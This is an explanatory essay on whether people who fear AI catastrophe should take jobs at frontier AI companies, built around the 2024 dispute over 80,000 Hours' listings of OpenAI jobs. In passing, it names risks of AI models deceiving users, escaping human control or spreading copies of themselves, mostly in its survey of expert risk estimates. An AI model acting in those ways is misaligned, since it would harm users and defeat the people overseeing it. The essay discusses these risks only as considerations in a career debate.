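# Working for AI companies: simple moral verdicts or case-by-case weighing of consequences

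## What is in dispute, and what does one need to know to follow it?

Many engineers and researchers now have to decide whether it is right to work for an AI company. In the standard example, a company building advanced AI offers a safety job to an engineer who believes that AI may cause human extinction. She would look for signs that the company's models deceive users, and try to train that behavior out. Her work might make the technology less dangerous, but it might also help the company build it sooner or make a reckless company look careful.

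People who share her fear disagree about what she should do. Some think the answer is simply that nobody should help the companies, because they are gambling with everyone's lives. Others think it depends on which company it is, what the job involves, who would take it and what that person would do otherwise. Part of the dispute is moral, about whether good results can excuse helping with something wrong. But much of it is factual, about how dangerous the technology is and how much a single employee can change.

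### What the companies do, and why worried people join them

A frontier AI company develops the most capable general AI models; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. Its researchers first train a model on a very large body of text and other data (pretraining), then refine it for particular tasks and shape how it behaves (post-training). The company tests the model, sells access to it and starts on a stronger one. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that over 100 experts helped to produce, sorts the dangers into malicious use, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons; malfunctions, including humans losing control of an AI system; and wider disruption, for instance of the labour market. In 2025 twelve companies published or updated plans for managing such risks, though most of what they promise is voluntary.

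Many of the people who agonise over these jobs come from effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for ways to do the most good. Effective altruists have increasingly treated AI as a threat to humanity on a par with nuclear weapons. Critics cited in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reply that this preoccupation with speculative futures distracts from harms AI already does, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that grew out of the movement, advises people who want to reduce the risks AI poses to humanity and runs a widely used job board. Its guide, *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially revised in August 2024), gives "it's complicated" as its recommendation and is the fullest statement of the case-by-case approach.

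According to the guide, the main reason for someone afraid of AI to work at a company building it is access. A safety researcher inside a frontier company may get stronger models, more computing power, more information and better collaborators than one outside, and someone writing the company's safety procedures can talk to the people who will have to follow them. Another hope is that one careful company will lead the others to take similar precautions. Anthropic published a "responsible scaling policy" in the summer of 2023, a set of commitments tying safety measures to its models' abilities, and within about a year OpenAI and Google DeepMind had created comparable schemes. A careful company could also warn the world credibly if it found danger in its own systems, or lobby for useful laws. The experience is also valuable to people who plan to spend their careers on AI risk.

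80,000 Hours admits that most of these benefits depend on the company staying at the cutting edge, which means the company must keep developing the technology that worries some of its employees.

### Safety work and capabilities work

Capabilities work is work that mainly makes AI systems more powerful or brings them sooner. Pretraining research is a clear example, and was the job of Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning. Safety work aims to reduce the harm AI systems may do. It includes alignment research (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model), and information security (including keeping thieves from copying a trained model).

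Safety staff are a small share of AI companies' employees. 80,000 Hours thinks the overwhelming majority of roles at frontier companies speed up the arrival of very powerful AI, including sales, marketing, fundraising, recruitment and operations, because they make the company more successful. It advises readers to avoid such roles unless they trust the company's leadership enough to want the company as a whole to succeed.

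A job title does not always show which kind of work the job involves. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to give the kinds of answers that people rate highly. Researchers widely regard it as an alignment technique, but it also made models much more useful, which arguably attracted users and money and sped up the field. The guide guesses that much alignment research still reduces risk on balance, but acknowledges that people who know the field disagree about which research does.

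The boundary has also moved since the guide's revision. In 2024, 80,000 Hours reported a general view that fine-tuning and building applications sped up the development of powerful AI less than training ever larger models did. By early 2026, Bengio and colleagues found that improvements in capability increasingly came from techniques applied after the initial training. An engineer who chose a post-training job in 2024 because it seemed less harmful would have to reconsider that choice.

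### The moral vocabulary

Consequentialism is the view that acts are right or wrong only because of their consequences. On this view, an engineer should take a job at an AI company if taking it leads to a better world than anything else she could do. She cannot know that in advance, so she will normally go by expected value, which she calculates by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Suppose she sees a 60% chance that her work lowers the risk of catastrophe by one in a million, and a 40% chance that, by speeding the company up, it raises the risk by two in a million. The expected change in risk is (0.4 × 2) − (0.6 × 1), an increase of 0.2 in a million. On these invented numbers she should decline, even though her work would more likely help than hurt.

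Deontology is the view that duties and other people's rights limit what one may do to get good results. A deontological bar is a rule that forbids an act even when breaking the rule would have better results. For example, if there is a duty not to help expose people to mortal danger without their consent, it may rule out the job even if the engineer's own work would make those people safer.

In virtue ethics, which starts from character, the right choice is the one an honest, brave and sensible person would make. The engineer has to ask herself whether she wants the job out of courage or for the salary, and whether she would still speak plainly after three years among colleagues who believe in the company.

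The dispute between people who condemn jobs at AI companies outright and people who weigh the consequences corresponds only loosely to the one between deontologists and consequentialists. A consequentialist can favour a flat rule against these jobs, reasoning that people calculate badly when a large salary depends on the answer. A deontologist can hold that the duty forbids building dangerous systems but not guarding them.

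### Four things a verdict can be about

When somebody says that working for an AI company is wrong, the verdict may concern any of the following:

- **The company.** Is it wrong to run this business in this way?
- **The role.** Does this particular job make matters better or worse?
- **The person.** Is this engineer, with her skills, weaknesses and alternatives, someone who should take it?
- **The public recommendation.** Should a charity, a university or a friend with a large audience encourage people to apply?

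A person can answer these questions differently without contradiction. The clearest example is the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who in November 2025 left Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker with close ties to effective altruism, to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. In the essay announcing the move, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith 2025), he put the probability that technology of the kind Anthropic builds destroys humanity's entire future in double digits. He wrote that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone, that neither Anthropic nor anyone else has an adequate plan for building superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) safely, and that the benefits do not currently justify the danger. He judged what the companies are doing severely, but judged this particular role, and himself as the person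 to fill it, favourably.

80,000 Hours likewise judges the role separately from the company. It guesses that securing powerful systems against theft does good however irresponsible the company is, while the value of a communications job depends heavily on whether the company deserves to succeed. It also considers who takes the job, preferring people who understand the risks well, question what they hear, resist social pressure, and have arranged their money and their lives so that they can quit.

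A public recommendation is different again, because whoever makes it does not choose who acts on it. An adviser might tell a level-headed friend to accept an offer but refuse to advertise the same job to thousands of strangers, either because some of them would be easily swayed or because the advertisement itself lends the company respectability. The 2024 argument over the 80,000 Hours job board was mostly about this kind of recommendation.

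A simple verdict usually starts with the claim that a company's business is wrong, then concludes that the job is wrong and that nobody should take it or recommend it. Each conclusion needs its own argument. Case-by-case weighing has the opposite weakness, since someone comparing roles can easily forget to ask whether the business should exist.

### How large do experts think the risk is?

The dispute arises mainly among people who think the risk from AI is large. Someone who considers it negligible will see a safety job at Anthropic as a well-paid software job, open to the same objections as a job at any big technology company. At higher estimates of the risk, the company looks worse, because it exposes billions of people to a danger they never accepted, but the safety job looks more valuable, because there is more danger to remove. With about eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of killing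 everyone amounts to 80 million expected deaths, and lowering that chance by 0.0001 percentage points would save 8,000 lives in expectation. Two people can therefore agree on the size of the risk and reach opposite conclusions about the job.

Some of the high estimates come from current and former employees of the companies. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, according to *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026). He considered the risk from existing models low and believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but added that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given a 10–25% chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation, as quoted in *An International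 Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The mathematician Klainerman (2026) cites two higher estimates in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave about 50%, with no date attached. Marcus Williams of OpenAI gave 70% within three years, assuming neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown.

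These are individuals, and people who spend their careers on a danger tend to rate it highly. Surveys of the wider profession produce lower numbers. In 2023 AI Impacts, a research group that regularly polls AI researchers, wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in six leading venues and received 2,778 responses. One version of a question asked for the probability of AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 people who answered that version gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high answers. Worried researchers might have been more likely to reply, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* points out that the invitation did not mention risk, and that respondents who had thought little or very little about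 smarter-than-human machines gave the same median of 5%. This is a good answer to the charge of bias, but the figure is less reassuring as a forecast if people who have hardly considered the matter give the same one.

A University College London survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), analysed 4,260 responses from mid-2024, about 4% of the researchers invited. Asked what one thing most worried them about AI, only 3% named existential risk, and 87% thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. These results are compatible with the 5% median, since a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about fraud, but they suggest that the engineer with the job offer is unusual in her profession.

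The most detailed recent assessment of AI risks is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). It is a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The study recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, each with at least two years in a relevant post or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk or governance. Of these, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran from September to November 2025. The study covered 24 kinds of risk, but participants rated the severity only of those they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people judged each one. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to September 2030. They did this once assuming business as usual and once assuming that organisations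 and governments make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. It gave the highest chance, 21.5%, to AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception, weapons design or spreading copies of themselves, and the next highest, 21.0%, to weapons and cyberattacks. With pragmatic efforts, the panel estimated 12% for both. For misalignment, meaning AI that acts against human goals or values, it estimated 9%, eight points lower than under business as usual.

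These numbers are easy to misuse. "Catastrophic" in this study meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, which is terrible but far short of extinction. Environmental harm scored 12% even with the pragmatic efforts in place. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a far stricter threshold, such as 800 million deaths, produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, and that forecasters in one such tournament put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. They also warn that experts who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their peers, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher odds than proven forecasters do. The study is decent evidence that people who work on AI risk expect a serious chance of very large harm within a few years, but it provides little evidence about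 extinction.

For nearly all the risks, the panel held developers of general-purpose AI, along with governments and regulators, highly or primarily responsible for addressing them, and judged users and the general public the most vulnerable. Saeri and colleagues add that a developer who slows down to invest in safety bears the cost alone, while society at large benefits. An engineer who joins a developer's safety team would work for an employer that has much of the responsibility but also a commercial reason to neglect it.

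## Why did a job board become the test case?

On 3 July 2024, the argument over AI company jobs began on the EA Forum, the main discussion site for effective altruists. In *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board*, the pseudonymous user Raemon (2024) asked the charity 80,000 Hours to stop advertising jobs at OpenAI and urged similar organisations to do the same. Raemon chose 80,000 Hours because its board seemed to be the largest channel from effective altruism into such jobs. Raemon also opposed advertising jobs at Anthropic, but found that case less clear.

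The job board was a good test case because 80,000 Hours had to decide whether to publish each vacancy without knowing who would apply, so it could not leave the matter to individual circumstances. The board also gave critics something specific to ask for, since a charity can quickly delete a listing, while thousands of private career choices are hard to campaign against.

### The charges against OpenAI

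The first of Raemon's four main grounds was a broken promise. OpenAI had said it would give 20% of its computing power at the time to its superalignment team, which worked on keeping superintelligence under control. According to Raemon, the team received nothing close to that, and OpenAI disbanded it when Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, left.

The second was secrecy. OpenAI had pressed departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company or reveal that the agreements existed. 80,000 Hours confirms in its career review that OpenAI used financial incentives to get these signatures until May 2024, when a public outcry ended the practice. The agreements also made it harder to judge the company's other conduct. An earlier group of safety researchers had left without much public complaint, but Raemon guessed that most of them were bound to silence, so their silence was no reassurance.

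The third ground was former OpenAI board member Helen Toner's account of the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. As Raemon relayed it, the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and Altman did not tell it that he owned the OpenAI startup fund. Toner also said that he gave the board false information about the company's safety processes and lied to other members to push her out.

Finally, several former employees thought OpenAI's safety culture was not on track to handle AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most intellectual work). Leike and another former employee, Daniel Kokotajlo, had said so publicly, and others had told Raemon in private. But Raemon would not have bet that Leike and Kokotajlo wanted everyone else to leave. Raemon also knew people still at OpenAI and respected their judgement in at least some areas.

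Most of these charges are about whether people can believe what OpenAI says, and only indirectly about how dangerous its technology is. They are especially awkward for a job board because its staff learn what a job involves largely from the employer's description.

The proposal was narrower than its title suggests. Raemon wrote that it might be right for some individuals to work at OpenAI, and might even be necessary for good people to work with harmful companies. But Raemon thought that doing so usefully would take unusual skill. A safety researcher would have to get on with the leadership while keeping her moral judgment, and tell research that helps with extinction risk from research that mostly improves next year's product. When a commenter, JackM, suggested that such skills were common among effective altruists, Raemon disagreed sharply, replying that even someone at the 99th percentile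 of the movement would not be competent enough. In Raemon's view, the idea became worth discussing at about the 99.5th percentile, and people at that level did not find their jobs on a job board.

Raemon also disagreed with the advice in 80,000 Hours' long career review of such jobs, but was content for the site to keep it because it at least sets out considerations for readers to think through. Raemon thought OpenAI could in principle recover its standing. An apology from Altman or a new safety team would count for little, since the company could do the minimum needed to look good. Altman's departure would prompt a real reassessment. Raemon might also reassess if other senior leaders clearly admitted what had gone wrong, held Altman to account, and explained what would change their plans for building larger models.

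### Recommending the job without the company

Conor Barnes, who ran the job board, replied within two hours and agreed that OpenAI had been manipulative. Barnes had also lost confidence that it would put existential safety first. But Barnes wrote that the board points people to roles where they can work on an important problem or gain the experience to do so later, and does not endorse the organisations, some of which had missions Barnes disagreed with. 80,000 Hours has since stated in its guidance on the board that a listing means "we endorse the role, not the organisation".

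Information security was Barnes's best example. Even if OpenAI were reckless and cared nothing about human extinction, it would not want competitors to get its models, and the world is also better off if nobody steals them. Because the company's interest matches the public's here, a security engineer can expect her employer to fund her work and act on it for purely selfish reasons. Raemon called this position reasonable and disagreed only weakly, arguing that OpenAI had exploited effective altruists and should find its own security staff.

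Barnes defended safety research too, even if the researchers lacked political power and came second to the people making the models more capable. This case is harder to make, because a company can hire alignment researchers, praise them in public, and then deny them computing power or ignore their findings when a product is due. A commenter named Rebecca argued that calling a role a chance to do good already judges the organisation, because it implies that a newcomer who knows nothing of its internal politics can do the job. The superalignment team had apparently lacked the computing power its work required, and a researcher without it also gains little useful experience.

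Jeff Kaufman, another effective altruist in the thread, saw no tension, arguing that an organisation can do great harm overall while the right person does great good by joining it to work on the right thing. He is correct that the two judgements are logically separate. Rebecca objects that they are not separate in practice, because evidence against the company is also evidence about whether the job is as advertised. Her objection is much stronger against a research post than against a security post.

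### Telling a safety job from a safety label

Safety-washing is the use of safety language or safety staff to make a company look more careful than it is. Raemon asked Barnes how 80,000 Hours would notice if OpenAI did this with a vacancy. Raemon presumed that the job board would not list just any job OpenAI labeled "alignment science", and asked how likely it would have to be that a job was safety-washing before Barnes stopped listing it, and what evidence would raise that likelihood.

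Raemon used a live OpenAI advertisement for an alignment researcher as an example. Most of the listed duties, such as writing clean code for training models and running experiments to see which changes are real improvements, would suit a capabilities job just as well. OpenAI also sought people eager to "push the frontiers of what state-of-the-art language models can accomplish". Raemon estimated a 60% chance that this was really a capabilities role with some lip service to alignment.

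Barnes declined to give a probability but described a method. 80,000 Hours already left some safety-sounding roles at OpenAI off its board because it wasn't confident in their focus, and Barnes was moving towards judging whole teams instead of single advertisements. Barnes approved the Alignment Science team, which worked on making AI follow human intentions when people can no longer check its work directly, and the Preparedness team, which tracked catastrophic risks. Barnes was more cautious about Safety Systems, where safety work might blend into product work. A team would lose its listings if it published no relevant safety research within about a year, or if OpenAI rewrote the team's stated goal with less emphasis on safety. Barnes acknowledged that this approach depends on the team descriptions not being straightforward lies.

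Raemon thought that was too trusting of a company that had just broken a written promise to a safety team. Lying was only one of several possibilities, which look much the same from outside. OpenAI might work on the alignment of existing models and learn things that will matter for much more powerful ones. It might sincerely believe it was learning such things and be wrong. Or it might call the work alignment for good publicity.

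Barnes's tests would catch a team that produced nothing. They would be much less useful against a team that steadily published work on making products more obedient. They could also take a year to work, and the people who answered the advertisement would have spent that year in the job. But Raemon's argument needed correcting too. Its first version cited OpenAI's relaxation of its rules on military use as another broken commitment. Raemon removed the example after Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected that OpenAI had never promised to refuse military customers. Habryka also argued that calling every policy change a betrayal makes it harder to hold a company to the promises it did make.

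### What readers take a listing to mean

Readers may misunderstand what a listing means, however carefully 80,000 Hours defines it. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher long active in effective altruism, argued that when a charity's whole brand is careers that do good, many readers will take its job board as approval of the employers, particularly since the charity does approve of many of them. He proposed splitting the board in two. One part would list only organisations that 80,000 Hours was happy to endorse, where a newcomer could simply help with the employer's existing work. The other would list any role that might do good, and would preferably have a different name.

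Cotton-Barratt also said he would change his mind if a survey showed that fewer than 10% of the board's visitors took a listing as a kind of endorsement. Nobody in the thread produced such a survey. The evidence people offered was anecdotal and mostly supported him. Yonatan Cale wrote that effective altruists, himself included, had long treated the board as a list of high-impact jobs, even though the disclaimers were always there. Three weeks into the discussion, Linda Linsefors looked for the new OpenAI disclaimer and couldn't find it.

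Habryka distrusted any scheme that treated readers as unsophisticated. He wanted 80,000 Hours to recommend whatever jobs it judged best and to be brutally frank about the employers. He saw it as a kind of rating agency, and thought a rating agency that cannot give bad ratings is useless. He reminded the forum that people had trusted what effective altruists said about Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and that this had done enormous harm.

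Habryka then drafted an example of such a notice. It held OpenAI responsible for substantial harm and compared taking a job there to joining a large tobacco company in the hope of reducing the damage its products do. The comparison condemns the company, but someone who joins a tobacco firm to make cigarettes less deadly may be doing good. The draft left room for safety and computer security jobs while advising against nearly all others.

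Cotton-Barratt could not endorse Habryka's opening paragraph. He preferred courtesy in public, partly because blunt attacks turn small quarrels into large ones, and he thought the draft overconfident. In his own version, he wrote that thoughtful people disagree about whether to pause AI development or speed it up, concluded that helping OpenAI with its mission was "not obviously good", and kept the tobacco comparison, saying it might be appropriate. Habryka disagreed with this version but called it defensible. By then the two nearly agreed on what to do about the jobs, but they still disagreed about how harshly a charity should speak of a company to which it sends applicants.

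### Whom would a listing help?

A commenter named Elizabeth asked what advertising the jobs added, leaving aside whether they were good. Because OpenAI was the most publicised AI company in the world, she argued, anyone who learned of its safety jobs only from 80,000 Hours was unlikely to contribute much to safety. A listing might persuade someone who already knew of OpenAI and was hesitating, but mainly by lending the job the charity's good name, which was the effect that worried the critics. She did not think disclaimers could fix this. A stern warning might even make the job more attractive, since readers would assume that only a great opportunity could justify listing something so dangerous.

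This was perhaps the most effective argument in the thread, because it does not depend on the jobs being bad. Kaufman conceded that he was not convinced the listings would change anybody's plans for the better. He would not object to dropping OpenAI's safety roles for that reason, though he saw little harm in keeping them. The listings could still help readers who know all about OpenAI but don't know which few of its many vacancies involve serious safety work, if 80,000 Hours sorts them well. Elizabeth also made an exception for information security jobs, since a skilled security engineer might never have thought of applying to an AI company.

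Elizabeth also proposed a firm rule that a job board should not list employers that have used pay their staff had already earned as leverage over them. OpenAI had done this by threatening to take away the shares of departing employees who would not sign. Kaufman called the behaviour terrible but opposed the rule. He argued that employers can treat staff badly in many ways that have little to do with how much good the work does, and that any firm rule will eventually exclude a job worth taking anyway. He gave the example of a key government post with very low pay, which someone with savings might rightly accept.

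Elizabeth answered that low pay is visible from the start, whereas OpenAI had misled people about material facts of the job and could not be trusted to keep any bargain. This argument is better than the rule it was meant to support. If OpenAI breaks its bargains, a safety researcher should expect less computing power and less freedom to speak than it promises her, and any honest calculation should value the job less as a result. One can accept this without supporting a ban, and Kaufman counted the dishonesty against OpenAI but did not treat it as decisive. He did say that he would favour a divided board, much like Cotton-Barratt's, if many of its readers were newcomers who ignore disclaimers.

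### Was it a moral rule in disguise?

JackM suspected that the proposal rested on deontology or virtue ethics, a feeling that one should not support a bad organisation, and had little to do with consequences. He wrote that OpenAI would fill the jobs anyway, so it was better for people who cared about safety to have them. He thought they were unlikely to change the company from inside, but that success "could mean everything", and he doubted that most people had a better chance of making a difference elsewhere.

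Raemon answered on JackM's own terms, arguing that the record suggested safety-conscious people at OpenAI did not achieve much, especially if they arrived from a job advertisement without a plan for a hostile workplace. Raemon's forecast, which evidence could overturn, was that the average recruit would do slight harm. The effect would be close to zero because someone else would otherwise take the post, but it would be negative because OpenAI was good at hiring able people and steering them into capabilities work.

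So JackM's charge does not fit Raemon's argument, which weighs consequences to reach a fairly simple policy. It comes closer to fitting the psychologist Geoffrey Miller, who joined the thread on 12 July to support Raemon. Miller called for stigmatising work in the whole AI industry as a moral evil, though he too argued that this would reduce the risk.

Raemon did not expect delisting to put pressure on OpenAI either. Another commenter, Ben Millwood, doubted that anyone at the company would be bothered by it, and Raemon agreed that effective altruists had no bargaining power. The benefit would have to come from effective altruists seeing the company more clearly, and from a few of them turning down jobs in which they would do no good.

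### How the board changed

80,000 Hours never removed OpenAI from its job board, but it had begun to narrow its listings before Raemon's post and later rewrote its warnings several times. In February 2024, staff member Benjamin Hilton still wrote that working at a leading AI company could be the best career step for some readers "even in non-safety roles", and gave this as the core reason for listing such jobs. Remmelt, a critic who quoted the passage in the thread, had complained to the charity privately in May 2023 and publicly in early 2024. He said that each time, staff took down one job and referred him to their articles. 80,000 Hours restricted its OpenAI listings to information security and direct safety work only after the scandals of spring 2024.

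When the argument began, the note on OpenAI's listings called it a "leading" company, linked to the career review for "considerations", and mentioned news stories about OpenAI's safety work. One commenter thought this gave far too rosy an impression of a company that so many safety staff had just left. On 5 July Barnes replaced the reference to news stories with a statement that 80,000 Hours recommended specific positions at OpenAI, but not necessarily others.

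The version of 8 August went further. It called OpenAI a "frontier" company, a word Raemon had suggested because it confers less status. The charity now said it "posted" opportunities rather than "recommended" positions. The text linking to the career review now mentioned "concerns about doing harm", a change Barnes also made for Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and a last sentence mentioned concerns about OpenAI's HR practices. Raemon called the new version an improvement. Neel Nanda also welcomed it but thought the HR link led to the wrong scandal. The link went to an article about clauses that kept staff from talking to regulators, and he would rather warn a friend that OpenAI had been willing to threaten millions of dollars in shares it had already paid out.

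By 2026 the language was much harsher. On the board's page *OpenAI*, as of March 2026, 80,000 Hours cited concerns about the company's safety record and said it did "not recommend almost any roles" there. The charity still listed safety, policy and security jobs because OpenAI might build AGI within a decade, which could make that work extremely important. Its page *Google DeepMind* was milder and stayed close to the August 2024 wording, but that text dates from December 2025, so the difference may reflect timing as much as the charity's opinion of the two companies.

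The strongest warning appeared in late November 2026 in 80,000 Hours' *Anthropic*, although even Raemon had found the case against Anthropic less clear in 2024. The warning covered the whole industry. The charity wrote that the frontier companies were speeding towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their own successors, and that this was "gambling with our future". It advised readers to take a safety role at such a company only if they had a confident case that it would do more for safety than their other options, and had checked that case with other people. In 2024 the charity had said that these jobs might do a lot of good and left readers to look into the concerns. Now it expected applicants to prove the case first, which is close to Raemon's point about needing skill and a plan.

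80,000 Hours kept the vacancies up anyway. On 11 November 2026 it listed 39 roles at Anthropic and 28 each at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, all in safety, policy or security. Google DeepMind's total had more than doubled from 12 the previous December.

Other sites republish the board's listings. In August 2026, *The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board*, which takes most of its entries from 80,000 Hours and another careers charity, Probably Good, advertised an OpenAI job researching the safety of recursive self-improvement. The entry listed "direct high impact on an important cause" under "routes to impact".

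## What is the argument for plain condemnation?

Geoffrey Miller thought the people arguing over the job board had made an easy question hard. In July 2024 he told effective altruists to stop overthinking it, because "Some ethical issues are, actually, fairly simple". His comment is only a few paragraphs long, but it does give reasons, which amount to five premises:

1. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and even Anthropic are knowingly and recklessly exposing everyone to a risk of extinction.
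2. Effective altruists have spent a decade trying to influence these companies from inside, and have failed.
3. Government regulation shows some signs of success but will probably come too slowly.
4. Moral stigma, meaning public disapproval that makes it shameful to belong to an industry, can cut the industry's funding and its supply of talent.
5. Stigma works only if the message is unqualified. People who approve of some jobs in the industry undermine their own attempt to shame it.

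Miller concluded that effective altruists should call for an immediate pause in AGI development, stigmatise any work in the AI industry, and stop advertising its jobs.

### Two arguments in one

Miller's comment combines a moral argument with a strategic one. The moral argument depends only on the premise about recklessness and an unstated assumption that nobody may help or endorse a business that gambles with everyone's lives. If that is right, the work is wrong even when refusing it changes nothing. In the strategic argument, Miller uses the other premises to predict that condemning the industry will lower the risk of extinction. He wrote that stigma was "much more likely to reduce AI extinction risk" than attempts to steer the companies from inside. This is a claim about consequences that evidence could show to be false.

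A strict consequentialist who accepted Miller's forecast would have to join the campaign, while a deontologist might agree that the work is wrong and still refuse to shame the people who do it. Miller's disagreement with 80,000 Hours is therefore not just one between deontology and consequentialism.

The two arguments can also lead to different conclusions about the same job. Under the moral argument, a security engineer at OpenAI, for example, deserves condemnation only if she is helping with the gamble, and perhaps she isn't. Under the strategic argument, this hardly matters, because any exception would blur the message. The strategy may therefore require people to denounce someone they privately think is doing good, which is awkward for a campaign that promises moral clarity.

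Miller later narrowed his condemnation somewhat. Oliver Habryka, who had drafted the harsh notice about OpenAI for the job board, told him that he supported stigma against people responsible for building superhuman AI but not against everyone "associated with" it, a phrase that would also cover people trying to stop it. Miller largely agreed, and said he did not object to developers of self-driving cars and other specialised systems. But he did not exempt safety staff at the frontier companies, and in the same discussion he called technical safety work "often little more than safety-washing".

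The premise about recklessness fits some people better than others. Miller pointed out that nearly all the leading AI scientists and company heads had signed a public statement on extinction risk in 2023. A commenter named Richard replied that several prominent people, such as Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, did not share the fear. "Knowingly" is a fair word for an executive such as Dario Amodei, given his own estimate of the danger, but it is less fair to an engineer who sincerely thinks the danger is negligible, although she may still be careless. The claim that inside influence has failed depends on what staff have won and on how the companies would have behaved without them.

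### How stigma is supposed to work

Miller had explained how the strategy would work a year earlier in *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI* (2023). He wrote it for an AI forecasting contest, in answer to a question about the chance of AGI by January 2043. He thought most forecasters focused on the technical difficulty and assumed that money and talent would keep coming in. He argued that public anger could cut off both.

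In Miller's theory, which comes from moral psychology, people treat harmful things as evil to limit their spread. Moral disgust works by contagion, so anyone who deals with an evil thing becomes tainted too. Generations of films and novels have already prepared the public to fear AI. Miller expected public anger to start with familiar harms, such as lawyers and accountants losing their jobs, pornographic fakes and erotic chatbots, or criminals using AI systems to kill.

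The anger would then slow AI at four points:

- **Talent.** Friends, spouses and landlords would shun AI researchers, many of whom would move to cybersecurity or gaming. Miller thought them especially vulnerable because they were used to admiration.
- **Funding.** Investors who avoid tobacco and weapons would avoid AI as well. A tainted laboratory would drag down the share price of the corporation that owned it, until the corporation sold or closed it.
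- **Suppliers.** Cloud providers, banks, lawyers and even caterers would refuse the companies' business.
- **Law.** Governments would find it easier to pass bans and enforce them, since people who think an activity evil will report it. Miller cited the bans on chemical weapons after the First World War and on human cloning.

The essay took no position on whether such a backlash would be good. By July 2024 Miller was recommending one, which needs a separate argument. Most of the anger the essay predicts comes from lost jobs and obscene software, which would upset people whatever effective altruists said. The forecast that the public will turn on AI is therefore weak evidence that a small movement can cause or hasten the backlash by refusing to list vacancies.

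The timing is also doubtful. Miller rejects regulation as too slow, but he expected the anger over unemployment to come within 5 to 20 years, which is also slow. A sympathetic commenter, havequick, feared that people would recognize the threat only shortly before AI could replace them, when strikes and votes would already be becoming less effective. Another reader doubted that the outrage would lead to the right measures, because misuse of today's AI would probably provoke it, while the gravest danger lay elsewhere.

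People also can't easily control how strong a stigma becomes. In the comments, Miller hoped for "just the right amount" of stigma, enough to pause AI for a few decades without anybody attacking researchers or executives. Havequick also wanted the movement to stay peaceful, but thought fine-tuning the stigma was neither feasible nor desirable.

### Does disapproval cut off money?

Economists have tested something close to the funding claim by studying divestment, in which investors sell their shares in a company because they object to its business. If enough objectors sell, the share price has to fall to attract other buyers, and the company must then offer higher returns when it raises new money. *The Impact of Impact Investing* (Berk and van Binsbergen, 2025) calculates the size of this effect in the United States. Socially conscious investors hold less than 2% of stock market wealth, they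 shun about a quarter of firms, and other investors see the shunned shares as good substitutes for the rest. The return a shunned company must offer investors, called its cost of capital, therefore rises by only 0.44 basis points, for example from 10% to 10.0044%. Objectors would have to make up over 80% of the market to have a significant effect.

Other researchers have also found little effect on share prices. Columbia Business School's *Does Divesting Sin Stocks Really Hurt Targeted Companies* describes a study by three economists who followed alcohol, gambling, tobacco, weapons and fossil fuel companies over twenty years. After allowing for differences such as size, profitability and past performance, they found that these companies were worth no less than others. *Economics and Climate Justice Activism* likewise concludes that divestment campaigns did no significant economic damage to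 fossil fuel corporations. Prices may still react to divestment news. Gas Outlook's *Viral divestment pledges tank gas, oil major shares* reports that the 40 biggest US fossil fuel companies lost 3.1% of their value, or $14 billion, as divestment announcements went viral. But a fall in the share price does not by itself stop a company from drilling.

Loans are different, since the Columbia Business School article reports that the shunned companies did pay more for new debt, especially those in tobacco, gambling and fossil fuels. *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies* (Green and Vallee, 2024) provides the best evidence that withdrawing money can change what an industry does. It studies banks that had promised to stop or limit lending to coal companies. A coal company may also borrow less because it is shrinking, so to isolate the effect of the policies, Green and Vallee looked at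 which banks each company had relied on before the policies existed and how strict those banks later became.

A one standard deviation increase in a company's exposure to strict banks reduced its yearly debt issuance by 20%, with little sign that other lenders or shareholders filled the gap. Exposed companies were also more likely to retire their coal plants. Whitehaven Coal's finance chief described the company's banking relationships as strong in 2020, but by 2023 found it "increasingly difficult" to attract outside funding. Green and Vallee first estimated that the policies had prevented one gigaton of greenhouse gas emissions by 2021, then lowered the figure to 0.62 gigatons in the journal version of *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies*.

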